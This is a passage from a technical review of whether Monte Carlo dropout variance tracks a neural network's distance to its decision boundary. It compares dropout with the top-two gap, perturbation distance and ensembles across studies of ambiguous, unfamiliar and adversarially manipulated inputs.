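The search found mismatches far more often than random sampling did. On MNIST, 30% of its images had a label other than the requested one, compared with 0.3% of random images. The human check confirmed 9.3% of the searched images as errors, compared with 0.22% of the random ones. High dropout uncertainty was therefore a good guide to images that had crossed into another class. This supports the converse claim to some extent, although an image on the wrong side of a boundary need not be close to it.

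However, a person rejected 69% of the search's mismatches on MNIST and 34% of the random ones. Byun and colleagues conclude that pursuing uncertainty made the images less realistic. But the rejected images include some that looked real and belonged to another class, and those may well have been borderline. The two methods also scored about the same on a standard measure of how far a set of images differs from real data, and the search scored slightly better on Fashion-MNIST. So the experiment shows that high variability leads to a mixture of ambiguous and unrealistic images, but not in what proportions.

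Byun and colleagues also report that they had to keep the latent vector as short as image quality allowed to get realistic results. Their MNIST vector had 32 numbers, while SINVAD's had 400. This makes it more plausible that some of SINVAD's digits were subtly unfamiliar to the classifier, even though people accepted most of them as digits. On current evidence, SINVAD's high scores probably reflect closeness to the boundary combined with either unfamiliarity or a weakly determined part of the boundary. Smith and Gal's result suggests that closeness alone would have produced much lower scores.

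### How later generators verify closeness

Newer boundary-testing methods do not rely on dropout to establish that an image is borderline. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, from 2025, presents a generator called Mimicry. It takes an image's second most likely class as the target and mixes in features of that class, using a generative network that controls coarse shapes and fine details separately. The paper's "boundary distance" is the Euclidean distance between the vector of class probabilities and an even split between two classes. A 60–40 split scores 0.14, and a certain prediction scores 0.71. With many classes, the gap between the top two probabilities can be small just because both are low. An image with 5% for one class and 1% for the next has a gap of only 0.04, but its boundary distance is about 0.67.

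The study compared Mimicry with SINVAD on five datasets. SINVAD came close to an even split on MNIST, where its difference from Mimicry was not statistically significant. It did less well on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and particularly badly on CIFAR-10. In 30% of its CIFAR-10 images and 59% of its ImageNet images, the original class was no longer among the two most likely, so the image was not at that class's boundary. SINVAD's search often stopped early on both datasets, and its outputs looked blurred instead of changed in content.

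These results cast doubt on the second row of the 2020 table. The images may have been reasonably close to the boundary if the row describes SVHN, but if it describes CIFAR-10, as labeled, blurring may account for much of the 0.7853 score. The later study used a different classifier and a fixed budget, so it cannot establish what happened in 2020, but it shows why a high dropout score should not replace a check of how close the images are to the boundary.

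An image that a classifier splits evenly between two classes can look like neither class to people. For each dataset, about 20 people looked at ten images per method and chose every class they recognised. On MNIST, they chose one of the two boundary classes for 88% of Mimicry's images and 63% of SINVAD's. On ImageNet, the figures were 25% and 31%, even though Mimicry's images divided the classifier's probability almost evenly.

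A more direct check is to locate the boundary between two images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) mix the latent codes of two classes and search for the smallest share of the second class that changes the prediction. They use binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step by testing its midpoint. Ten steps locate the change of class to within about a thousandth of the path between the two codes. If the prediction changes more than once along that path, the search may miss the first change, but it still finds a real crossing.

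Merabishvili and colleagues keep a pair only if its two images are similar in structure and in pixel values. The boundary runs between the two images, so neither is farther from it than the pixel difference between them. They cap this difference at 0.2 but do not state whether they divide it by the number of pixels, so it cannot be compared with the lengths that Paiton and colleagues report. Two people then judged whether the changed image was still a valid example of its class. On MNIST, they judged 11 of 25 images from the basic method valid, and 20 of 25 when the researchers moved the latent codes partway towards their average, which makes images more typical. The images judged valid are borderline for the network but clear to a person, the opposite of what SINVAD was designed to find.

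Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, likewise move an image's latent code towards examples of other classes and record whether the prediction changes. To motivate the method, they map a digit classifier's entropy between the 8s and the 9s, using one ordinary run per image. Entropy is high in the middle, where the classifier gives each class a probability of about 50%. This agrees with Smith and Gal's entropy map, but neither map shows whether dropout would make those predictions vary.

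Paiton and colleagues and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) both search directly for a small change that alters an image's class. The size of that change also gives an upper limit on the image's distance from the decision boundary. This limit can be loose for generated images, because the fast gradient method worked much less well near points that were not chosen to be close to the training data. Near such points, the network's output hardly responds to small changes, so the search has little to guide it. Binary search between two images avoids this problem because it does not depend on that response.

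Each of these checks takes less computation than dropout or measures distance more directly. One run gives the top-two gap, and about a dozen can precisely locate a crossing on a given path, while a usable estimate of dropout variance may take 100. Dropout can still distinguish images that the other checks cannot. Two images with an even split may differ as much as inputs X and Y, where the model is undecided about X under every mask but confidently assigns Y to opposite classes under different masks. Someone choosing which boundary images to label next might prefer images like Y, because labeling them could do more to determine where the boundary lies.

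The pairs from binary search would also test the original idea much better than SINVAD's images did. An experimenter could run dropout on images from the same generator at several known distances from a crossing along the same path. Decoded images of equal latent distance that never change class could serve as the missing control group. If variability rose towards the crossing and stayed low in the controls, closeness would be the likely cause. None of the studies described here reports this measurement.

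## Comparisons with other measures of closeness

Several other measures of closeness need less computation than dropout variance or locate the boundary more directly. Dropout variance should track boundary distance better than they do, or add information they lack, to justify 100 runs per input. Most studies have compared the measures by how well they predict classification errors, so there is less evidence about closeness itself than one might expect from the number of studies.

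### The rival measures and their costs

The top-two gap takes the least compute, because it needs only one ordinary run. Kang and colleagues switched to it for the journal version of SINVAD. With many classes, the difference between the top two logits identifies a near-tie better than the difference between the top two probabilities. For example, probabilities of 5% and 1% are 4 points apart, as are 52% and 48%, but the logit difference is 1.61 for the first pair and 0.08 for the second. Neither version measures the slope, which determines how far the input has to move to close the gap.

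Another measure of closeness is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. DeepFool, as Mickisch and colleagues describe it, searches for this perturbation by treating the network as linear around the current image and taking the shortest step to the boundary of that linear approximation. It repeats this from each new image until the predicted class changes. Each step requires gradients for the rival classes, so the search takes far more computation than one run of the network. The length of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) calculates such bounds with both DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. When two searches give different lengths for the same image, the shorter one is the better estimate.

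For discrete inputs, one can check every neighbour. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026) classifies short DNA sequences, called reads, by which of three virus genomes they came from. A read has 101 positions, each holding one of the four bases or an N for an undetermined base, so 404 other sequences differ from it at exactly one position. Boundary Status is how many other classes the classifier assigns to these neighbours, from 0 to 2. A read with a value above 0 is on the boundary.

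Neighbor Similarity takes account of how many neighbours get a different class. Karr and Ruane define it through the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a share q of the neighbours has the same class as the read, their definition reduces to

Neighbor Similarity = 1 − √(1 − √q).

The similarity is 1 if all 404 neighbours agree and 0.965 if one differs. In a related case study, the most extreme read had 393 neighbours with a different class, which gives 0.09. A read can be one base away from a different prediction and still have a similarity of 0.965, so, like dropout, the measure reflects the effect of typical disturbances more than that of the most damaging one.

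Checking 404 neighbours takes more runs than most dropout studies use. The method is even less practical for images, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has about 6,000 neighbours that differ by one brightness step in one of its 3,072 pixel values, and probably very few of them would change the prediction.

Disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks is the measure most similar to dropout variance, since both keep the input fixed and move the boundary. The main drawback of ensembles is training, which Labach and colleagues note takes much more computation, while Monte Carlo dropout adds none. According to Asgharnezhad and colleagues, however, dropout's uncertainty estimates are less well calibrated than an ensemble's, largely because they depend heavily on the dropout rate.

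### The missing correlation with measured distance

No published study appears to report a correlation between dropout variance and measured perturbation distance. The nearest evidence comes from retrained networks. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the size of the perturbation needed to change an example's classification with a "retraining distance", which reflects how the example's evaluation changes when the decision boundary shifts. The two measures correlated very strongly on the three smaller datasets. On ImageNet, perturbation size correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and model confidence.

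These results support the idea that moving the boundary can reveal which inputs are close to it, but they do not show that dropout moves the boundary in a way that reveals them. In the regression experiments by Djupskås and colleagues, dropout masks did not reproduce the disagreement between separately trained networks.

A study of the gap between the top two logits shows how researchers could do the missing test. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network "margin-consistent" if ranking inputs by this gap gives the same order as ranking them by boundary distance. They prove that the gap can separate inputs perfectly at every distance threshold if and only if the network is margin-consistent. If the two rankings disagree on even one pair of inputs, no cut-off on the gap can separate that pair correctly when the distance threshold falls between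 them.

To test real networks, Ngnawé and colleagues ran a search called FAB on 10,000 test images per dataset, measuring distance as the largest change to any pixel value. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It reached 0.86, so the measures agreed on about 93% of pairs. The correlation was strong for most networks but weaker for two, so a small gap does not reliably indicate closeness in every network.

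All these networks had been trained to resist manipulated images. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that distance may not be meaningful for fragile networks, where every image is vulnerable. In the last layer, the logit difference is also exactly proportional to the distance from the boundary in feature space if the weight vectors of all pairs of classes are equally far apart. Dropout variance has no such guarantee, as the earlier two-unit counterexample showed.

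The same procedure would work for dropout. An experimenter would need a network trained with dropout, distances from at least two search methods, and enough masks to keep sampling noise from weakening the correlation. If variance tracks closeness, it should correlate negatively with distance. The experimenter could then plot variance against distance for individual images. Low-variance images near the boundary would contradict the claim that closeness implies high variance, and high-variance images far from the boundary would contradict the converse.

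A strong correlation between dropout variance and distance to the boundary would not show that dropout adds information beyond the top-two gap. In the earlier approximation for two classes, (p(1 − p))² s², the factor p(1 − p) depends on that gap, so variance could correlate with distance even if the logit's spread s were the same for every input. The experimenter should therefore also compare images with nearly equal gaps and check whether the more variable ones are closer to the boundary.

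### Whether variability adds to the top-two gap

*Calibrated and uncertain?* compared six methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, on two-class problems, and suggests that the standard deviation of the predicted probability may add little information to its average, p. The data had two features, and the true probability of each class depended only on a point's distance from the centre. For all six methods, the standard deviation was roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)). It peaked near p = 50%, but the height of the peak differed between methods.

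If this relationship were exact, ranking points by dropout variance would give the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two averaged probabilities, and the spread of the runs would provide no information beyond their average. The relationship is only approximate, so deviations from it could still carry information, but the study does not examine whether they do.

In a calculation from the same paper, the exact Bayesian variance of the class probability is m(1 − m)/(N + 3), where m is the average probability and N is the number of observations at one location, assuming no initial preference between the classes. At an average of 50%, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points after 10 observations and 1.6 points after 1,000. An ideal variance could therefore distinguish a poorly supported tie from a well-supported one. This is useful information about the amount of evidence,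 but not about distance to the decision boundary.

In *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) looked for images on which the top-two gap and dropout give conflicting results. They plotted each image by its top-two gap, calculated without dropout, and by the share of dropout runs whose predicted class differs from the one predicted without dropout. Unlike the usual variation ratio, this share can be high even when all the dropout runs predict the same class. For example, it is 100% if they all predict "cat" but the run without dropout predicts "dog".

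Ordinary images mostly had a large gap and few changed predictions, while manipulated images had a small gap and their predictions changed often. In ResNet-20, ordinary images averaged a gap of 0.945 and 7% changed predictions, compared with 0.016 and 87% for images from the Carlini–Wagner attack. But in LeNet-5, a small network, ordinary digits changed class in 31% of runs despite an average gap of 0.99, so a large gap without dropout does not guarantee stable predictions with dropout.

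Zhang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the off-diagonal cases, altering the pixels of 200 correctly classified images per network. They counted a gap as small if it was below 0.3 and large if it was above 0.7. They counted an image as stable if fewer than 40% of its predictions changed and unstable if more than 60% did.

| Network | Images found with a small gap and stable class | Images found with a large gap and unstable class |
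|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 142 | 176 |
| NIN | 198 | 194 |
| ResNet-20 | 200 | 192 |
| MobileNet | 88 | 81 |

The small-gap images are counterexamples to the claim that predictions vary near the boundary, if "near" means a small gap between the top two probabilities and "vary" means that the predicted class changes. On ResNet-20, their average gap was about 0.065, equivalent to a split of 53% to 47%, but only about 12% of the dropout runs changed the class. Either the dropout masks barely moved the logits, or dropout shifted the average prediction away from the tie. In the second case, the images were near the ordinary network's boundary but not the averaged classifier's.

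The large-gap images are weaker evidence against the converse. On ResNet-20, 181 of the 192 were misclassified, the average gap was 0.92, and 91% of predictions changed. The dropout runs may have largely agreed on another class, perhaps the correct one, in which case their variance would be low. These images show that the network with dropout disagrees with the network without it, but not that the runs disagree with one another. The search also shows that both kinds of image exist, without showing how common they are among ordinary photographs.

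Zhang and colleagues also compared how well the measures distinguish manipulated images from ordinary ones. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen ordinary one. On the three smaller networks, the AUC was above 99% for the gap, 86–96% for the usual variation ratio and 82–92% for mutual information. But Weiss and Tonella (2022) explain in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* that this comparison favours the gap, because many attacks stop as soon as one class overtakes another, which leaves the top two probabilities almost equal.

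Attacks that continue past the boundary are a more informative test. In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) attacked one image with increasing strength and measured its dropout variance over 50 runs, averaged across classes. The variance was close to its maximum at the strength where the predicted class changed, and fell as the attack pushed the image farther into the wrong class. A measure of closeness should show this pattern, but the result comes from a single image, and they plotted the variance against the permitted change to the image, not its measured distance from the boundary.

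Their results for many MNIST images partly agree. The table gives the AUC for separating manipulated images from ordinary and randomly noisy ones, at two limits on how much each pixel can change. "Balance" is the average of p(1 − p) over runs and classes. It is high when each run divides its probability between classes, even if all the runs are identical.

| Attack | Variance, limit 0.12 | Variance, limit 0.30 | Balance, limit 0.12 | Balance, limit 0.30 |
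|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Basic iterative | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Projected gradient | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The basic iterative attack continues after the class has changed, and its images are much harder to detect by variance at the higher limit, whereas DeepFool stops near the boundary and its images remain detectable. On CIFAR-10, however, images from the basic iterative attack were easier to detect at the higher limit, with the AUC rising from 0.82 to 0.89. Variance must therefore depend on more than how far an image has moved past the boundary.

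Variance did better than balance in a few cases. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, variance had an AUC of 0.94 at the lower limit, compared with 0.88 for balance. For the basic iterative attack at the higher limit, balance did better, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.89 for variance.

Tuna and colleagues combined these scores with one they call "closeness", which measures how well an image's internal features match the class the network predicted, not the image's distance to the boundary. For the basic iterative attack on MNIST at the higher limit, closeness had an AUC of 0.98, while dropout variance had only 0.60. Including closeness allowed the combined detector to reach 0.99 despite the poor performance of dropout variance.

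### Success at ranking errors

In an early language study, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) separated the average of the dropout runs from their spread. Their system could decline questions it was likely to get wrong. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on an equal mixture of similar questions and questions from a different source. For each confidence score, they measured coverage, the share of questions the system could answer while keeping a given accuracy.

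| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, one run | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Low dropout variance | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Averaging the runs gave better results than a single run, but using their variance alone halved the coverage at 80% accuracy. This may be partly because an answer with a very low average probability must also have a low variance, so a score that favors low variance may rate a very doubtful answer as safe.

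Weiss and Tonella compared the measures on image and text classification by using each one to rank test inputs, aiming to place misclassified inputs early. They trained 100 networks per task and scored each ranking from 0% to 100%, where a random order would be expected to score about 50%. For dropout, they used the variation ratio over 200 runs. The altered test sets add inputs with realistic damage, such as blurred images or mistyped words.

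| Task | Top-two gap, ordinary / altered | Dropout, ordinary / altered | Time, gap / dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% / 88.6% | 97.4% / 90.6% | 1 s / 221 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% / 71.8% | 83.7% / 73.1% | 2 s / 392 s |
| Film reviews | 73.5% / 68.9% | 60.4% / 56.6% | 3 s / 364 s |

Dropout did slightly better on the altered images and worse everywhere else, and it took more than 100 times as much computation. Its large deficit on film reviews may come partly from the use of the variation ratio, which is 0 for every review on which all 200 runs agree and so cannot rank those reviews. Dropout variance might have done better.

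None of these rankings tests whether a score measures distance. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem. It approximates an image's distance to the boundary by the share of 50 dropout runs that agree on the most common class. It groups labelled images by this share, calculates the network's accuracy in each group, and uses the results to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled images. The estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points.

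Hu and colleagues conclude that a network has similar accuracy on inputs at similar distances from the boundary, but they did not measure those distances. The method would work just as well if dropout agreement reflected image quality, familiarity or anything else that predicts errors.

An input can also be misclassified far from a boundary or classified correctly close to one. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses drawings of curves, where a known rule determines whether a curve crosses itself. About 53% of misclassified curves were very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of regular samples. Closeness was therefore strongly associated with error, but the other 47% or so of errors were farther away. Paiton and colleagues studied photographs that were classified correctly, even though an imperceptible change was almost always enough to reach a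 conventional network's boundary.

Karr and Ruane produced a more extreme separation by randomly changing bases in the training reads. Once each base had about a 75% chance of being changed, all four classifiers assigned almost every test read to the adenovirus genome. Since only a third of the test reads came from that genome, most predictions were wrong. Yet neighbouring reads nearly always got the same class, so most of the errors were far from any boundary. A score that correctly measured distance would have ranked these errors as safe.

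## Tests on ambiguous, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

An uncertain prediction gives little indication of why an input is difficult. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) searched the 300 of 10,000 MNIST test images with the highest predictive entropy under an ordinary classifier for digits that could belong to more than one class. It identified 18 candidates and considered only a few of them clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the classifier failed to recognise with confidence. These scores came from single runs without dropout, but dropout scores can have the same problem. Benchmarks that separate the kinds of difficulty can show which raises a score most.

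### Ambiguous inputs

Weiss and colleagues call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. This definition depends only on the classification problem, not on any network's decision boundary. They expect ambiguous images to lie close to the boundary of a well-trained classifier, but did not measure any distances.

Their generator, AmbiGuess, trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters of the latent space, and AmbiGuess then decodes points from the gap between them into images. An auxiliary network estimates the probability of each class, and the test set includes only images for which the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25. Unlike SINVAD, AmbiGuess does not use the classifier under test, so it cannot favour places where that classifier's boundary is unusually weak.

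Whether such an image is borderline for a network depends on the network's training. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits gave the two intended classes the highest probabilities for 95% of the ambiguous test digits, with an average entropy of 1.22 nats. Networks trained only on ordinary digits did so for 32%, with an average entropy of 0.73 nats. An image designed to be ambiguous therefore may not lie near a network's boundary between the two intended classes. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the networks trained on the mixture also gave some probability to other classes.

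Weiss and colleagues compared 16 scores on the networks trained on the mixture, so that the ambiguous images would not also be unfamiliar. The table gives the AUC for separating each kind of difficult image from ordinary ones, with MNIST first in each cell and Fashion-MNIST second. Corrupted images have realistic damage, and invalid images come from the other dataset, such as a digit shown to a clothing classifier.

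| Score | Ambiguous | Manipulated | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap, one run | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Predictive entropy, dropout | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Variation ratio, dropout | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
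| Distance from training activations | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

The study did not include dropout variance. The closest substitute is mutual information, which ranked ambiguous images above most ordinary ones. If the ambiguous images were near the decision boundary, this supports the claim that predictions vary more there. But a single run without dropout separated the two groups better on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a threshold on mutual information would also flag a larger share of the invalid images, which were digits, than of the ambiguous clothes.

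The high AUC on MNIST can be consistent with Smith and Gal's finding that mutual information stayed roughly flat between two digits in latent space, because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. Suppose that an ordinary digit's highest probability alternates between 99.7% and 99.9%, while an ambiguous digit's alternates between 48% and 52%. By Toure and Stephens's approximation, the mutual information is about 0.00025 nats for the ordinary digit and 0.0008 nats for the ambiguous one. The ambiguous digit ranks higher even though its predictions barely vary, and a difference that small would be invisible on a plot.

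Weiss and colleagues also scored ensembles of 20 separately trained networks. The ensembles' mutual information had an AUC of 0.84 for ambiguous digits but only 0.57 for ambiguous clothes, compared with 0.73 for dropout on the clothes. The separate networks largely agreed about the ambiguous clothes, which is expected if the training data were sufficient to learn how ambiguous those images were. Dropout masks still produced more disagreement on these images than on ordinary clothes. This is useful for finding borderline inputs, but it is evidence against interpreting the spread as model uncertainty.

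An older benchmark, Dirty-MNIST, comes from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes its three parts as ordinary MNIST digits, ambiguous digits decoded from points between the latent codes of two real digits, and Fashion-MNIST images, which serve as unfamiliar inputs. Networks train on both kinds of digit but not on Fashion-MNIST. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls the benchmark the main community standard and uses it for two tests, one comparing ordinary with ambiguous digits and the other comparing all digits with Fashion-MNIST images.

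Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs need separate tests because one score can respond to both. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions overlapped heavily between ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images of clothes. The paper separates the two by also measuring the density of training examples around the input in the network's feature space. An input is classed as unfamiliar if the density is low, and as ambiguous if both density and entropy are high.

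Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous digits in this benchmark are labelled with only one class. They also object that its makers used uncertainty scores to help select the images, which makes the benchmark circular as a test of such scores. They inspected 300 of their own images per dataset and judged few of the digits to be bad, but many of the clothes look like two items laid over each other, because most pairs of clothing classes have no realistic intermediate. They left an experiment with human judges to future work, so the AUCs above measure how well dropout finds images designed to be ambiguous, which may differ from the images people disagree about.

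### Unfamiliar inputs

Invalid images are an extreme case of unfamiliarity. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) includes subtler ones. Ray trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested how well various scores separate CIFAR-10 test photographs from house numbers, photographs of 50 unrelated classes such as flowers and household items, and random noise. The dropout version had a single dropout layer before the final layer, with a rate of 0.5, and Ray calculated mutual information from 20 runs.

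| Score | House numbers | Unrelated classes | Noise | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Highest probability, one run | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Variance across five networks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Dropout averaged 0.873, less than 0.01 above the ordinary network. Even this small lead may not come from the spread across dropout runs, because the dropout network also classified more accurately (93% against 87%). Ray's own method averaged 0.948, but it trained its final detector partly on other house numbers and noise images. With an AUC of 0.84, a familiar photograph still gets a higher dropout score than an unfamiliar one in about one pair in six.

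Earlier experiments on digits gave better results. In *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017) left one digit out of the training data at a time and treated it as unfamiliar. The standard deviation across dropout runs, averaged over classes, separated the missing digit from the others with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98, and the average over the ten digits was 0.954. One minus the largest averaged probability, which ignores the spread between runs, reached 0.951, so measuring the spread added almost nothing.

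A handwritten 8 is clear to a person even if the network has never seen one, so its high score reflects unfamiliarity and not human ambiguity. The score may also reflect closeness to the boundary, since a network without a class for 8 could easily assign similar probabilities to 3 and 9. The results of Krueger and colleagues and of Ray show that a high score need not mean an ambiguous input, but neither study measured how far these images were from the boundary.

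Dropout can also miss unfamiliar inputs completely. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) tested the predictive entropy of 30 dropout runs. On networks trained with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it detected blurred and badly cropped photographs well, with an area under the precision–recall curve above 0.83, where 1 is perfect. On a clothing classifier, it failed to detect noise images whose pixels were each randomly set to one of two extreme values. Since mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, any noise image with an entropy near zero must have produced nearly the same confident prediction in every run.

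The earlier two-class ReLU network without bias terms shows how both outcomes can occur. Scaling up an input to that network moves it far from the boundary, and the dropout variance approaches f(1 − f), where f is the share of masks that put the input on the less common side. Scaling does not change f. Suppose the logit is roughly normally distributed across masks. If its mean is 4 standard deviations from zero, f is 0.003% and the variance approaches 0.00003. If its mean is half a standard deviation from zero, f is 31% and the variance approaches 0.21.

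Far from the data, the variance therefore depends on whether different dropout masks happen to give similar outputs in that direction, which training examples elsewhere do little to determine. The noise with extreme pixel values has very strong contrast, which may produce large logits of the same sign under nearly all masks. Sjögren and Trygg did not test this explanation.

### Manipulated inputs

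Manipulated images provide a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can move the same photograph to different positions relative to the boundary. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that such images do not lie among natural ones and distinguished three situations:

1. The image has crossed the boundary but is far from the training data of the class the network now predicts.
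2. It is near that class's data and far from the boundary.
3. It is near both that class's data and the boundary.

Feinman and colleagues identified images far from the data by measuring the density of training examples of the predicted class around each image, using the activity of the last hidden layer. They added dropout variance to catch images that look normal by density but lie where the network is unsure, which should include those near the boundary. An image close to the data and far from the boundary could escape both measures.

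Their networks had a dropout rate of 0.5, and the score was the variance over 50 runs, averaged across classes. They altered only images that the network had classified correctly, and also made a noisy copy of each with random changes of comparable size. The table gives the share of manipulated images with a higher dropout variance than their original and than their noisy copy.

| Attack | MNIST, original / noisy | CIFAR-10, original / noisy |
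|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, stopped on crossing the boundary | 99.2% / 99.5% | 83.4% / 83.3% |
| Basic iterative, continued well past it | 60.7% / 35.6% | 4.0% / 3.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 92.2% / 79.5% | 74.7% / 68.2% |
| Saliency map | 98.7% / 97.5% | 93.5% / 87.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% / 96.6% | 92.9% / 88.2% |

The two versions of the basic iterative attack are the most informative. On CIFAR-10, continuing past the boundary made the average change to the image more than four times as large, and the density of training examples was lower than around the original photograph in 99% of cases. Variance fell below that of the original photograph in about 96% of cases, whereas it should have risen further if it mainly measured unfamiliarity. Variance therefore followed closeness to the boundary, as it did in the single image that Tuna and colleagues attacked with increasing strength.

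This is good evidence that dropout variance peaks where an image crosses from one class to another. It does not show that the variance adds any information beyond the top-two gap, which usually widens too when an attack continues past the boundary. Feinman and colleagues also did not measure how far past the boundary the images had moved.

The paper's best-known AUCs, which average 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on house numbers, come from a logistic regression that uses both dropout variance and density, not variance alone. For the CIFAR-10 images pushed well past the boundary, this combined detector reached an AUC of 95.4%, although hardly any of them had a raised variance. Either it detected them by their density or it learned to treat unusually low variance as a sign of manipulation. Feinman and colleagues plot detection curves for variance alone but give no AUC for it. The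 percentages in the table are not detection rates, because they come from comparing each manipulated image with its original, which a detector in use would not have.

Results for text classifiers were less clear. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found that detectors of manipulated text also perform better against attacks that stop as soon as the prediction changes, so they let the attacks continue until the wrong class had a probability of at least 90%, or 70% on one task. The table shows AUCs on the language model RoBERTa for one of these attacks, which replaces words with similar ones.

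| Score | Film reviews, stopped / continued | News topics, stopped / continued |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance, 20 runs | 91.1% / 89.2% | 97.6% / 93.5% |
| Highest probability, one run | 89.8% / 85.0% | 97.2% / 87.6% |

Dropout variance lost less than the highest probability when the attack continued. Many texts with a large top-two gap therefore still had unusually variable predictions, which counts against the converse claim if "near" refers to that gap. This also suggests that dropout variance contains information that the gap does not, at least about manipulation. Yin and colleagues obtained similar results on another model, BERT, but they averaged the variance over ten copies of each text with randomly masked words, so their score reflects the effect of masking as well as dropout.

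The contrast with Feinman and colleagues' images may reflect how far the images are from the boundary. At a probability of 90%, the slope of the sigmoid is still 0.09, over a third of its value on the boundary. When an attack pushes an image much further, the slope can be near zero, and dropout masks then hardly change the probability.

Some texts counted as missed manipulations may not be manipulations. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel altered film reviews. For one attack, 60% of the reviews that the full detector missed had really switched between positive and negative, compared with 14% of those it caught. A low score is appropriate for a review that now clearly belongs to the other class.

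Smith and Gal used photographs of cats and dogs to compare predictive entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the average prediction, with mutual information, which measures the disagreement between runs. They mixed manipulated photographs with ordinary and randomly noisy ones and checked how well each statistic picked out the manipulated ones. For the basic iterative attack, at the smaller of two limits on the size of the change, they report an AUC of 0.728 for mutual information and 0.071 for predictive entropy.

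An AUC of 0.071 is much worse than guessing because the manipulated photograph had the lower entropy in 93% of pairs. Entropy was still informative, since reversing the score would have given an AUC of 0.929, well above that of mutual information. Smith and Gal conclude that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, and that its predictions were more confident for the manipulated ones.

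Both results can hold at once. Suppose an ordinary photograph gets 70% for "cat" in every run, giving an entropy of 0.88 bits and a mutual information of 0. A manipulated photograph might get 99% for "dog" in 19 runs and 50% in the twentieth, giving an entropy of only 0.22 bits but a mutual information of 0.09 bits. The manipulated photograph has more variable predictions even though its top-two gap is larger. In this experiment, ranking photographs by mutual information would therefore tend to favour those that were less borderline as measured by the top-two gap.

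The result depends on the attack. For the fast gradient method, the AUC of mutual information was only 0.557, and it fell to 0.497 when Smith and Gal excluded photographs whose predicted class had not changed. Krueger and colleagues likewise found that dropout's spread did not rise strongly as they strengthened a fast gradient attack on digits. Smith and Gal add that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but that attacks too subtle for people to notice can still succeed. People can also craft inputs that keep dropout variance low, so a low score does not rule out deliberate manipulation.

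### How many flagged inputs are borderline

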